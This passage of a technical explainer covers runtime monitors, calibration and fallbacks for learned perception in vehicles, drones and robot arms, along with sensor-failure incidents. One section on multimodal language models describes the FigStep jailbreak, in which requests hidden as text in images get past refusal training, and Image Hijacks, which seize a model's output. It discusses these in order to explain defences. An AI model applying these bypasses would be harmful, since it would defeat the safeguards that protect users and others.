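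This requirement affects how the robot behaves even when nothing is wrong. In one example, an aircraft taxis using a camera network and must stay within 6 metres of the centreline. Its escape plan is to brake to a stop. The network's position estimate may be off by 1.3 metres and its heading estimate by 7 degrees. If stopping takes 20 metres (an assumed figure), a 7-degree error carries the aircraft about 2.4 metres sideways. An aircraft that appears to be heading straight down the runway must therefore keep its estimated position within about 2.3 metres of the centreline.

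The safety proof assumes that the surviving measurements are always accurate, that wind and other disturbances stay within known limits, and that the designers have identified a recovery set. It also assumes that the monitor trips by the time the network's error first exceeds the set amount.

No monitor does this every time, so the team calibrates one to miss only a chosen share of faults. It records trial runs in which the true position is known and notes the monitor's strangeness score at the moment each fault begins. It then sets the threshold so that nearly all of these scores would have tripped the monitor. With N recorded faults and a chosen tolerance δ, the probability of missing a new fault is at most

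δ + 1/(N + 1)

The method, called conformal prediction, requires no assumptions about how the network works, but new faults must come from the same range of conditions as the recorded ones. If conditions have changed, the bound on missed faults grows by an amount that nobody can calculate tightly without further assumptions. A useful monitor that misses at most 5 per cent of faults requires 20 recorded faults, while one that misses at most 1 in 10,000 requires 10,000.

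The team tested the planner in two drone simulations with a perfect monitor. In the first, the drone lost its vision while landing, so it aborted and flew away. With an ordinary planner, it crashed. In the second, the drone had to cross a road where it must not land. It slowed down and kept a landing place on the near side within reach until it had found a plan for reaching the far side. With a planner that waited for the fault before looking for an escape, the drone landed on the road.

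The taxiing simulation used a realistic monitor. The team trained the camera network on 40,000 pictures from clear mornings, then tested it in rain, snow and darkness. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The share of missed faults stayed within the bound at every tolerance, and false trips were close to zero at tolerances down to 5 per cent. In the runs the team shows at a 10 per cent tolerance, the aircraft never left the runway. Without the fallback, it would have left the runway in over 80 per cent of the runs in which the monitor tripped.

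These results show that calibration can work with little data when the test conditions match the trial runs. A city street is harder because, although a parked car may be in a recovery set, the car has to reach that set first, and a pedestrian can step into its path after the camera has failed. Without obstacle detection, an escape plan can account for the pedestrian only if it allowed for that possibility from the start.

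### Obstacles in the blind spots

*Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing*, by Phan, Yang and colleagues, makes assumptions of this kind. Many cheap robots have a few narrow infrared or ultrasound sensors, and an obstacle in the gaps between them can go undetected. The paper's Simplex design assumes that every gap contains an obstacle as close as the sensor readings allow. The same reasoning applies when a sensor fails and leaves a new blind spot, so the design suits a vehicle that has switched off its camera network.

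The decision module works in four steps:

1. It determines everywhere the robot could be by the next check.
2. It enlarges that region to allow for braking and for obstacles that move.
3. It works out the nearest points at which an obstacle could be, including hidden ones.
4. If any of these points lies inside the enlarged region, the robot brakes fully.

Without further information, the robot could never move, because a thin enough pole could be touching it in a blind spot. The team therefore assumes that obstacles have flat sides, a minimum edge length and no corners sharper than a given angle. This is reasonable in a warehouse where someone knows the sizes of the shelves and pallets. If two thin beams are 30 degrees apart, a box half a metre wide that faces the robot squarely fits between them only if it is at least 0.93 metres away. A sharp corner pointing at the robot could come closer,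 which is why the team limits the angle.

The design's safety guarantee depends on how much the designers know about moving obstacles. If they know nothing, the guarantee covers only stationary obstacles. If they know the obstacles' top speed, they can guarantee that the robot will be at rest whenever a collision occurs. If they also know how fast the obstacles react and brake, the robot can stop early enough to leave them room to stop too. Phan and colleagues illustrate the approach with a simulated rover.

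On a street, the assumption would often force the vehicle to drive slowly. A pedestrian can walk about 3.5 metres in the time the example vehicle takes to stop from 10 metres per second, so the vehicle would have to slow down for any blind spot within that distance of its path, such as the gap between two parked vans. At 5 metres per second, the pedestrian can still walk about 2 metres before the vehicle stops, so on a narrow street with parked cars the vehicle might creep the whole way.

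### When the sensor model is wrong

Perception Simplex handles obstacles that the camera network misses, but the lidar can fail too. The decision module checks whether each obstacle on the lidar algorithm's list is also on the camera network's list. If the lidar stops working and its list is empty, the module has nothing to compare and leaves the camera network in control. The lidar therefore needs its own health checks, and the vehicle has to stop if the lidar fails. Bansal and colleagues assume that all data arrive fresh and valid, and leave it to other work to ensure this.

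They allow for fog and dust by reducing the lidar's range, provided that something else measures the visibility. They don't account for highly transparent, reflective or absorbent surfaces, which may return no usable signal at any distance. To address this, they propose adding verifiable algorithms for other types of sensor, each with its own model of what it can detect.

Even a working lidar has trouble detecting low objects. The 0.75-metre minimum height in the simulation was for the back of a saloon car, and a person lying in the road is much lower. The team proposes that a safety standard should set the minimum height, and that designers should then choose a lidar and a speed limit to match. A lower minimum height shortens the detection distance, so the vehicle needs either a lower speed limit or a lidar with more beams.

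Bansal and colleagues have proved that the algorithm separates obstacles from road, and they have extended the proof to slopes, raised obstacles and small measurement errors. The proof doesn't cover the later steps, in which the complete program groups the points into objects and filters out noise. If the filter removed a real pedestrian, the vehicle would hit her even though the proof still held. They list this as one of the main limitations of their work.

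All these results come from simulation or recorded data. The rover that Nesti and colleagues built is probably the closest hardware test, but its network steered by lidar, so the test did not show a fallback detecting something a camera network had missed. The team notes that harder visual tasks need deeper networks and special hardware. It suggests an intermediate step towards road trials, in which a physical vehicle drives while a digital twin copies its movements in a virtual world.

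Later designs aim to give the fallback more abilities. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) criticises Perception Simplex for covering only the existence of obstacles and for responding only with a full stop. *DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025) proposes a verified side with its own perception, planning and control, fed only by reliable sensors. The slides describe a design but no test. In this design, the verified side's capabilities determine the region in which the learned side may operate, so better perception in the fallback would also give the learned side more freedom.

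## What if the vision part is built into one large network?

All the designs so far can drop the camera network because its output reaches the rest of the system as a separate list of objects. Many newer systems have no such list. A single large network takes in camera images together with lidar data, motor readings or text, and developers train the whole network to produce detections, a path or a robot's next movements. Unplugging the camera removes its data but leaves in place the layers that combined that data with everything else, and those layers were trained with the camera always on.

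### Why a missing input is a strange input

Suppose an artificial neuron adds a camera value to a lidar value and signals a car when the total exceeds 9. A car gives 3 from the camera and 9 from the lidar, for a total of 12. An empty road gives 2 and 4, for a total of 6. If the lidar fails and the software replaces its value with zero, the totals drop to 3 for the car and 2 for the empty road, so the neuron never signals a car. A threshold of 2.5 would still separate the two cases, but nothing in training led to it. A real network contains millions of such sums, so a missing sensor is itself an out-of-distribution input, even when the scene is an ordinary street.

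Zeros are as ambiguous here as in a distance field, because an all-zero picture looks like a dark tunnel. Transformers, the type of network behind most recent robot and language models, allow a cleaner method. They cut each input into pieces called tokens and compute a weight for how much each token influences the result. Software can set that weight to exactly zero for every token from a dead camera. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a robot model, and changing the dead camera's pixels then had no effect on the robot's movements. This strictly isolates the camera inside a single network, but it does not make the remaining layers work well without the camera.

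Developers can train a network to work without one type of input, such as vision, by randomly removing that input during training. This is called *modality dropout*. How much it helps depends heavily on the network and on how they apply it.

### Blind with working cameras

Driving systems often combine sensor data in an overhead map called a bird's-eye view. The network divides the ground around the vehicle into a grid of cells and places both camera and lidar features in it. Lidar measures distance, so its features are easy to place. A camera pixel gives only a direction, so the network has to estimate distance before it can place camera features in the grid.

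In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested three detectors of this kind with either the cameras or the lidar removed. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. With both cameras and lidar, the detectors scored between 66.9 and 68.9. Without cameras, they lost about 10 points. Without lidar, all three fell to 0.0, although all six cameras were still working.

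The pictures contained plenty of usable information, since a detector the team trained on cameras alone scored 32.6 on the same data. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the collapse. First, the network can reach the right answer more easily from lidar during training, so it relies on lidar and the camera layers stay underdeveloped. Second, once bad lidar features enter the shared map, they can swamp good camera features in the same cells.

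Their remedy, Grace-BEV, keeps two routes from the camera images to the map. Route A uses lidar to work out where each pixel belongs. Route B estimates the distances from the images alone, so it still works when the lidar is dead. A small network called the router looks at the average and the maximum of the lidar features and computes a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1:

F = αA + (1 − α)B

If a map cell has the value 10 on route A and 5 on route B, an α of 0.8 gives 9 and an α of 0.2 gives 6.

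A gate then takes in the mixed camera map and the lidar's own feature map, which has bypassed the router. It computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every number in both maps and multiplies each number by its weight before the network merges the maps. The gate can therefore reduce the lidar features in one part of the map and leave them unchanged elsewhere, whereas α applies to the whole map.

The team trains all this in three phases:

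1. They start from a detector already trained on cameras alone and train route B without any lidar.
2. They freeze the layers that process images and lidar, and train only the router and the gate. Half of the training samples include both sensors, a quarter only the cameras and a quarter only the lidar.
3. They unfreeze everything and train the whole network gently with the same mix.

The order of training matters a lot. The detector scored 2.1 without lidar when the team skipped the camera-only phase, and 4.8 when they trained everything together from the start. With all three phases, the three detectors recovered to between 32.8 and 34.7 without lidar. Their scores without cameras also rose, from between 56.2 and 59.2 to between 63.6 and 65.7. The method added only 1.2 million parameters and slightly improved accuracy when both sensors were working.

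### How much to drop

Zhang and colleagues also varied the dropout mix. Half of the samples always had both sensors, and the team divided the other half in different ways:

| Samples without lidar | Samples without cameras | mAP without lidar | mAP without cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 5.2 | 60.8 |
| 25% | 25% | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| 50% | 0% | 32.0 | 34.8 |

The last row shows that training a network for one failure can make it worse at handling another. The original detector, trained with no dropout, scored 56.2 without cameras. Training that covered only the loss of lidar cut this score to 34.8.

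Dropout alone was also not enough. When the team applied the same mix to the original detector, without the second route or the gate, it scored only 12.1 without lidar, and its score with both sensors fell from 66.9 to 56.1. This may be a weak version of the method. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) modified the same detector more simply. Its network averages the two maps when both sensors work, and otherwise passes the surviving map straight to layers that both sensors share. The team froze the layers that process the raw sensor data and trained the rest on all three combinations of inputs. This version scored 20.0 on cameras alone, against 1.1 for the original, and lost nothing in mAP with both sensors. The two teams also trained their networks differently, so it isn't clear what accounts for the better result.

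### Reading the mixing coefficient

α tends to fall as the lidar gets worse, which makes it a candidate for a runtime monitor, but Zhang and colleagues caution against reading it as a calibrated measure of sensor reliability. Training sets α to whatever improves the detections, which may not match how much the lidar should be trusted.

In their results, α, the weight given to the route that depends on lidar, averaged 0.81 with a healthy lidar and about 0.49 with no lidar data at all. An alarm set to go off when α fell below 0.4 would therefore miss a completely dead sensor.

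One result is hard to reconcile with the others. With the lidar removed, the detector scored 24.1 when α was fixed at 0.5, but 32.8 when the router chose α, which averaged about 0.49. The router uses only lidar features, which should be much the same in every frame when there is no lidar data, so α should hardly vary. A difference of about 0.01 would then have to account for almost 9 points. The paper does not explain this gap.

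The comparison with a plain switch is more useful to a designer. Setting α to 0 by hand, to use only route B, gave 31.6 without lidar, while a separate camera-only detector gave 32.6. For a total failure, a line of code that reacts to missing lidar data does nearly as well as the learned router on this score, and its behaviour is much easier to check. The router is more useful in partial failures, because a weak lidar still provides useful data. When the lidar still had four working beams, the router scored 46.9, against 32.6 for route B alone.

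No router helps much when both sensors give bad data. In the team's heaviest simulated snow, which corrupted both images and lidar, the original detectors scored about 0.5 and the improved ones about 2.5. All the weather in these tests was simulated, and real snow may affect a network differently.

### Rival designs

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector, MoME, that keeps data from different sensors separate for longer. MoME starts with a fixed number of candidate objects, each tied to a place around the vehicle. Three decoders can turn a candidate into a detection. One uses camera features, another uses lidar features, and the third uses both. A router uses the features near each candidate to assign it to one decoder.

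When all sensors work, the router sends 94 per cent of candidates to the decoder that uses both cameras and lidar. When the lidar is missing, it sends 92 per cent to the camera decoder, and when the cameras are missing, it sends all of them to the lidar decoder. Because it routes each candidate separately, it can also handle a lidar that covers only part of the surroundings, whereas Grace-BEV's router has to choose one mixture for the whole scene.

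The team first tried a simpler method that ran all three decoders and kept the detection with the highest confidence score. This cut mAP from 70.3 to 33.4 even with healthy sensors. The decoders' scores were not on a common scale, so a poor detection from one could outrank a good detection from another. A design that picks its fallback by comparing confidence scores could fail in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues retrained several rivals under their own conditions, which makes the comparison fairer than setting each team's best figures side by side. These are their mAP scores:

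| Detector | No lidar | Lidar covers the front 120 degrees | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-AD, original | 0.0 | 21.1 | 57.3 |
| BEVFusion-AD with Grace-BEV | 34.7 | 42.1 | 65.7 |
| UniBEV | 33.5 | 38.9 | 57.1 |
| MoME | 40.6 | 48.6 | 61.4 |

MoME scores higher than Grace-BEV when the lidar fails but lower when the cameras fail. (Park and colleagues report slightly higher scores for MoME, 42.5 without lidar and 63.6 without cameras.) Even the best of these detectors loses more than a third of its score without lidar. The planner therefore has to receive a signal that the sensor is missing and slow the vehicle down, because a robust network may keep producing an object list that looks normal but misses more objects.

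Another approach is to predict the missing sensor's data. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) adds a module that stores features from the last six frames and uses them to predict the current ones when a sensor drops out. The module needs training, but the detector stays frozen, so a team can add the module to a finished product. It also covers moments when every sensor is out. If camera and lidar each drop out independently in 30 per cent of frames, both are missing in 9 per cent. At that 30 per cent dropout rate, the module raised the score of one transformer-based detector, CMT, from 42.9 to 58.8.

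Prediction suits short gaps. A pedestrian who steps out during the gap does not appear in the stored frames, so the prediction cannot include her. The module also stores its own predictions as history during the gap, so errors can build up. Later layers process predicted features as if they were measured, which is the same danger as with a frozen last value. Li and colleagues address this by estimating the uncertainty of each predicted feature and giving less weight to the uncertain ones.

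### From pixels to a path

End-to-end driving models produce the vehicle's path directly. They may also compute object lists, but the path does not have to depend on them, so blocking a list may have little effect on the path.

*Bridging Past and Future* (2025) includes a test of one such model, BridgeAD, with damaged camera input. With all cameras, its planned paths were on average 0.59 metres from those the human drivers took, and 0.09 per cent of them led to a collision. With only the front camera, the figures were 0.68 metres and 0.22 per cent. With blank images, they were 2.76 metres and 1.83 per cent, about 20 times the collision rate with all cameras. A blank image removes information, but it is also an unusual input that may make the path worse than having no image would, and the test does not separate the two effects.

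In *AppleVLM* (2026), a driving model that also uses language had a driving score of 59.2 with all its inputs, 33.6 without lidar and 29.8 without camera images. The score combines how much of the route the vehicle completes with a penalty factor for infractions, where 1 means none. With language as its only input, the model scored 2.6 and completed only 3 per cent of the route. It had so little opportunity to break a rule that its penalty factor was 0.80, better than the 0.61 it had without lidar, so infractions alone are a poor measure of a fallback.

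Some tests do not show how much a planner depends on vision. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites earlier work which found that removing the perception input barely changed the standard scores on recorded drives. Those scores depend mostly on the vehicle's own motion. If a car is travelling straight at 10 metres per second, a planner can predict its next second of motion quite well without camera input, and on a recording nothing happens if the prediction ignores a pedestrian. A planner that keeps its score when the cameras are switched off may be robust, or it may have made little use of them before. Distinguishing between the two requires a test in which the planner's output moves the vehicle.

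### Robot arms that lose a camera

Such tests exist for robot arms. A vision-language-action model is a single network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Jiang and colleagues tested two of them, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, on 18 simulated kitchen tasks. They first recorded which tasks each model could complete with all its cameras. They then repeated those runs and cut off a camera partway through to measure how much of that ability remained.

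When GR00T lost its wrist camera 30 per cent of the way into a task, it completed only 16.5 per cent of the tasks it had managed before. When it lost both cameras that overlook the scene, it completed 24.7 per cent, and when it lost all vision, 4.8 per cent. Losing the one camera close to the gripper did more harm than losing the two with a wide view, though the relative importance of the cameras can differ between models and tasks. In *See What Matters*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran robot models on the wrist camera alone and concluded that their baseline relied too heavily on the fixed overview.

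Jiang and colleagues then retrained the models with cameras missing in 40 per cent of cases, and added a module that predicts the missing views using a *world model*, a network that generates future images from the robot's commands. If the overview cameras fail, the world model predicts their views and also the view from the wrist camera, which still works. The software compares the predicted wrist view with the real one. If they differ too much, it stops using the predicted views for the rest of the task and marks the overview cameras as missing. It also stops using the predicted views after 64 control steps, or 3.2 seconds, even if the wrist views still match.

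This is a neat way to monitor something nobody can observe directly, but it can miss errors. A world model could predict the gripper's surroundings correctly and still be wrong about the position of a cup at the far end of the worktop.

With both measures, GR00T's completion rate after early loss of the wrist camera rose from 16.5 to 45.7 per cent. After early loss of the overview cameras it rose from 24.7 to 50.4 per cent, and after loss of all vision from 4.8 to 14.7 per cent. Most of the improvement came from training. On the team's overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.246, the retrained model scored 0.438 without predicted views, and it scored 0.462 with them. Extra training helped even with all cameras on. A version given the same amount of that training, plus the predictions, scored 0.351. The gains were smaller for π0.5, and there were none after early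 loss of the wrist camera.

Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, tested dropout on a physical two-armed robot. The robot's model receives images, an instruction and the motor currents, which rise when the arms press against something. They suspected that random dropout would not cure an over-reliance on vision, so they measured the reliance during training by adding up the attention weights for each type of input, the same weights that Jiang and colleagues set to zero for a dead camera. The team then dropped whichever input had the largest share of attention, and added a term to the training objective that rewarded an even spread across the inputs.

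The robot attempted six tasks, such as closing a zip and pulling out a plug, five times each. To simulate a fault, the team removed all the camera data at random in 10 per cent of the model's planning steps:

| Training | Successes with all inputs | Successes with intermittent vision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | not tested |

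The fall from 14 to 2 is large, given that the robot still had its cameras nine times out of ten. Shikada and colleagues noticed that the arms tended to jump when a plan made without vision arrived, and the jumps were smaller after targeted dropout. A single bad plan can make the robot knock over a bottle or lose its grip, and getting vision back a moment later doesn't undo the mistake.

The choice of what to drop may not explain the poor result for random dropout, because the random version also lacked the added term that rewards an even spread. The result also conflicts with the kitchen tests, in which random camera loss during training did no harm when all cameras were on. One possible reason is that Shikada and colleagues removed an input from up to 60 per cent of samples, and a third of the time that input was the instruction, without which the robot cannot know what to do.

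With targeted dropout, the robot failed all ten attempts to close the zip, while the ordinary model managed three out of five with working cameras. Gripping a small tab may require more reliance on vision than the training allowed, though the team says its observations don't establish this. The team also tested only brief interruptions, so the results do not apply to a camera that fails permanently.

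### Switching off the picture in a language model

Designers of multimodal language models, which answer questions about images as well as text, often worry about unsafe answers. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, largely with written examples. Images enter the model as tokens from an image encoder, and the model may not refuse the same requests when they arrive this way. Gong and co-authors showed in *FigStep* that an attacker can exploit this with pictures of text. A model may refuse a typed request but comply when the same words appear in an image accompanied by a harmless question.

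Vision is unusually easy to remove from models that combine it with language in one network. In many of these models, developers built the language part first and added the image encoder later, so the model already has a text-only fallback. Where developers trained on pictures and text together from the start, the training data will still have included a lot of text without pictures, which works like modality dropout.

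*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou et al., 2024) describes an early defence based on this. The model answers a question about an image and then judges whether its own answer is harmful. If it is, the model describes the image in words, and the system asks the question again with the description in place of the image. The dangerous content now arrives as text, where the model's refusal training applies. In the terms used for vehicles, the self-check is the runtime monitor, removing the image is the isolation, and the text-only model is the fallback.

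The method loses accuracy only on questions that the check flags. A description leaves out details, so a harmless question about the exact colour of a rash may get a worse answer the second time. If the check wrongly flags 2 in 100 harmless questions, and half of those change from a right answer to a wrong one, overall accuracy falls by one percentage point. A system that replaced every image with a description would risk a worse answer on every question.

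Its weakness is that one model does all the jobs. An input that leads the model to give a harmful answer may also lead it to pass that answer as safe, which is a common-cause failure. *Image Hijacks*, by Bailey and co-authors, found that specially made images can control a model's output while it runs. The model has to process the image again to describe it, which gives such an image a second chance to take control. A separate checker that reads only the text of the answer would not be exposed to the image directly, though the text could still mislead it.

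### Building a part that comes out

All of these methods leave the ability to use images spread through the network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to decide during training where an ability will sit. Normally, each training example yields a gradient, a list that shows how changing each parameter would affect the error, and the training software uses it to adjust the whole network. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. In simplified form, the change to the parameters θ is

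Δθ = −η · m(x) ⊙ g(x)

where g(x) is the gradient for example x, m(x) is the mask, η sets the size of the step, and ⊙ means multiplying item by item. The mask usually consists of ones, which let a change through, and zeros, which block it.

Suppose developers want the option of removing a model's ability to read text in pictures, which *FigStep* exploits. They reserve 50 of a layer's 1,000 units for that ability. During training, pictures that contain writing change only those 50 units, and all other examples change the remaining 950. The developers can later delete the 50 units, which should remove the ability.

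Deleting the reserved units can have side effects. The mask blocks changes during training but does not alter the values that flow through the network, so the other 950 units still receive the output of the reserved 50 and can come to depend on it, just as the driving detectors came to depend on lidar. Deleting the 50 then removes an input the others may rely on. Developers can guard against this by switching the reserved units off during some of the training, which applies dropout to part of the network instead of to a sensor.

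The opposite error is that some of the ability to read survives the deletion. If the developers fail to label a picture of a shop sign as containing writing, that picture trains the other 950 units to read. Those units also learn about lines and curves from ordinary pictures, so a little more training might be enough to teach them to read. After deleting the 50 units, the developers therefore have to test whether the model can still read and whether it has become worse at anything else. If it has become worse, they can restore the units from a saved copy, because they know exactly which ones they removed.

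## When should the switch trip, and when should it be reset?

A moving vehicle has a fraction of a second to decide whether to stop using its camera network, based on evidence that may be wrong, whereas developers can take their time when they delete units from a network. The vehicle must later decide whether to resume using the camera network.

### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the probability, given all the monitors' results, that the component is faulty. Let C_off be the cost of a false trip and C_on the cost of a missed fault. Switching the component off is a mistake only if it works, so the expected cost is (1 − p) · C_off. Leaving it on is a mistake only if it is faulty, so the expected cost is p · C_on. Switching off is the cheaper choice when

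p > C_off / (C_off + C_on)

If a false trip does 10 units of harm and a missed fault does 1,000, the switch should trip when the probability of a fault exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. The vehicle should therefore switch off a camera network even when it is 98 per cent likely to be working.

The harm from a false trip depends on the situation. With a lorry close behind, sudden braking could cause a crash. If that raises the harm to 200 units, the threshold rises to 17 per cent. If the fallback only slows the vehicle a little, the harm might be 1 unit, and the threshold drops to 0.1 per cent. A gentle fallback therefore lets designers set the switch to trip on much weaker evidence.

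The formula adds up harms to different people. False trips mostly harm passengers and the manufacturer, while a missed fault may kill a pedestrian who never chose to rely on the network. Someone has to decide how much weight to give a missed fault relative to a false trip, because the formula can't determine that.

### Rare faults and frequent alarms

When faults are rare, even a 1 per cent threshold is hard to reach. Suppose the network is faulty in one frame out of 100,000, and the monitor flags 95 per cent of faulty frames and 1 per cent of good ones. An alarm is 95 times as likely in a faulty frame as in a good one, so it multiplies the odds of a fault by 95, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,050. The probability of a fault is still below 0.1 per cent, so the vehicle should ignore the alarm. A second alarm, if it were independent evidence of the same fault, would raise the probability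 to about 8 per cent and justify a switch.

A system that tripped on every alarm would be unusable. At 10 frames a second, the monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces 360 false alarms an hour. If the system waits for three alarms in a row, and false alarms are independent from frame to frame, the chance of a false trip at any frame is 0.01³, or one in a million. That is about one false trip every 28 hours.

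False alarms in successive frames are correlated, because a reflection that sets off the monitor is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another. The 360 alarms then fall into about 180 runs an hour, and a quarter of the runs last three frames or more, so the same rule causes 45 false trips an hour. A team can get the real figure only by counting runs in recorded drives.

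Waiting for the third alarm also delays the trip by 0.2 seconds, during which the example vehicle travels 2 of the 10 metres it has to spare. A fault that appears in every other frame never produces three alarms in a row. Requiring three alarms in any five consecutive frames would catch it but cause more false trips.

### Braking for nothing

Automatic emergency braking overrides the driver, much as the F-16 system takes control from the pilot. In a false trip, it brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, overriding a driver who was doing nothing wrong, and the vehicle behind may not stop in time.

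NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers false braking in heavy trucks made by Daimler. Hyundai is recalling cars and pickups because software in their front cameras can apply the brakes too early and without warning. Consumer Reports gives the number of reports, and NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* gives the number of vehicles. Claims Journal (2024) gives the figures for a Honda investigation when it opened in March 2024. NHTSA has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*.

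| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler trucks, 2017–2022 | about 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13 reports |
| Hyundai, 2025–2026 | 421,000 | 376 | 4 | 4 |
| Honda, 2019–2022 | 250,712 | 46 | 3 (crashes or fires) | 2 |

About 7 per cent of the truck reports involve a crash, and one report involves a death. About 1 per cent of the Hyundai reports involve a crash. The true shares are probably lower, because a driver is more likely to report a crash than a brief jolt. Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by 5 miles (8 kilometres) an hour.

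NHTSA found that three versions of the Detroit Assurance braking system failed at similar rates, while Wabco's OnGuard had a significantly lower claim rate on the same truck models. A high rate of false braking is therefore avoidable. The claim rate alone doesn't show how OnGuard avoids it. OnGuard may be better at recognising obstacles, or it may require more evidence before it brakes and so miss more obstacles.

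NHTSA asks about the same trade-off in its July 2026 letter to Tesla. For each update meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, it asks how missed detections changed, and whether Tesla adjusted a threshold, added training data or improved the labels. Better data, unlike a higher threshold, can reduce both false braking and missed detections.

Suppose an update cuts false alarms from 1 per cent of good frames to 0.1 per cent, but the share of faulty frames the system catches falls from 95 to 80 per cent. Assume, as before, that a false trip costs 10 and a missed fault costs 1,000, and that the switch trips on every alarm. Over a million frames, 100 of them faulty, the total cost falls from about 105,000 to 30,000, but the system misses 20 faults instead of 5. A company that published only its reduction in false braking would leave out the increased risk to pedestrians.

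### A good altimeter and a bad accelerometer

Two well-documented failures show how switching off and switching back on can each go wrong. Neither involved a learned component.

On 26 April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land its uncrewed Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander flew over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high. The reading, which came from a laser rangefinder according to SpaceNews, was correct. But it differed from the software's estimate by more than the designers had expected, so the software treated the sensor as faulty and stopped using its readings. The lander completed its planned deceleration and estimated its altitude as zero when it was about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending at less than 1 metre per second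 until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

ispace had added the filter to protect the lander from a broken sensor. Whenever the estimate and the measurement were too far apart, the filter treated the measurement as wrong. The company had changed the landing site after the design review, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the way to the new site.

The cost rule suggests that the filter needed much stronger evidence before rejecting the rangefinder. The lander had nothing accurate enough to replace it, so a false trip could end the mission, as could a missed fault. When the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. The lander also needed a way to readmit the sensor. Comparing new readings with the old estimate would have kept failing because the estimate was wrong. Software could instead have checked whether the readings after the jump decreased at the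 same rate as the lander descended, which is unlikely with a broken rangefinder.

(ispace's second lander crashed too. The company had modified the software by then, according to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*, and the crash alone doesn't show whether the modification worked.)

Malaysia Airlines flight 124 got into trouble because its software started using a failed sensor again. On 1 August 2005, the Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth when its nose pitched up. It rose to about 41,000 feet, its indicated airspeed dropped from 270 to 158 knots, and the stall warning went off. The captain disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft returned to Perth and landed safely.

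The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traced the cause to a unit that supplies motion data to the flight computers. The unit has six accelerometers and can work with one out of order. Number 5 failed in June 2001, and the unit excluded it. Most failed accelerometers output zero, but this one could still produce high values. The unit restarted with the aircraft's electrical system, and its software did not check the stored record of the fault at start-up. When number 6 failed in August 2005, the software excluded it and began using number 5 again to calculate the data for the flight controls.

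The software had also gained a rule that reinstated hardware after a temporary fault if no further fault appeared. This is sensible for a loose connection, but hardware can run without faults for a while even if it hasn't been repaired. The tests before certification had never combined the three events that mattered: a failure that produced a high value, a restart and a second failure. After the incident, the manufacturer's tests of the corrected software included making several parts fail and then switching the power off and on.

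Because the unit tolerated faults, the airline also had little reason to repair it. The aircraft's maintenance computer logged an internal failure, but nobody had to replace the unit until a more serious message appeared, which happened only when number 6 failed. Boeing told the ATSB that airlines decide whether to remove the unit sooner for economic reasons, not safety reasons. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a paper about this flight, is named after this problem.

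A separate safeguard in the primary flight computer kept the upset from being worse by comparing the unit's data with a backup source and limiting the effect of extreme values. Boeing's analysis during development had indicated that such outputs could not occur and that the safeguard was unnecessary, but Boeing kept it.

### Rules for return

The strictest rule is to *latch* the component off until a person has inspected it. The original Simplex architecture worked this way, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* by Phan, Grosu and colleagues. Latching suits a cracked lens or a dead accelerometer, which won't recover by itself, as long as the record of the shutdown survives a restart. It is a poor response to glare from a low sun, which is temporary. Even at the optimistic rate of one false trip in 28 hours, a vehicle that runs 14 hours a day would need an inspection every other day.

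A waiting period, like the 20 seconds in He and Schumann's switching rule, keeps the component off for a set time after each trip. Rapid switching can be dangerous, because two controllers that each keep a vehicle stable can make it unstable if they alternate too quickly. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) presents an algorithm that calculates the minimum time a system with several operating modes should stay in one before switching to another. In the example vehicle, the waiting period should apply only to switching the network back on, since a delay in switching it off would leave a faulty network in use. Waiting also provides no evidence that the fault has gone, since a low sun that caused the trip will be just as low ten seconds later.

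Designers can also make the threshold for return stricter than the threshold for removal, a method called *hysteresis*. The vehicle might switch the network off when p rises above 1 per cent and restore it only when p falls below 0.1 per cent. With a single threshold of 1 per cent, the vehicle would switch the network off and on repeatedly if p hovered around that value.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) applies the same idea to a vehicle's position. Its Simplex design keeps a vehicle on a path, and V(x) measures how far the vehicle has strayed in position and heading. The fallback can recover from any state in which V(x) is at most c, but it returns control only when

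V(x) ≤ α · c

where α is a fraction that the designer chooses. V grows with the square of the error, so an α of 0.25 means that the vehicle must be within half the recoverable distance of its path.

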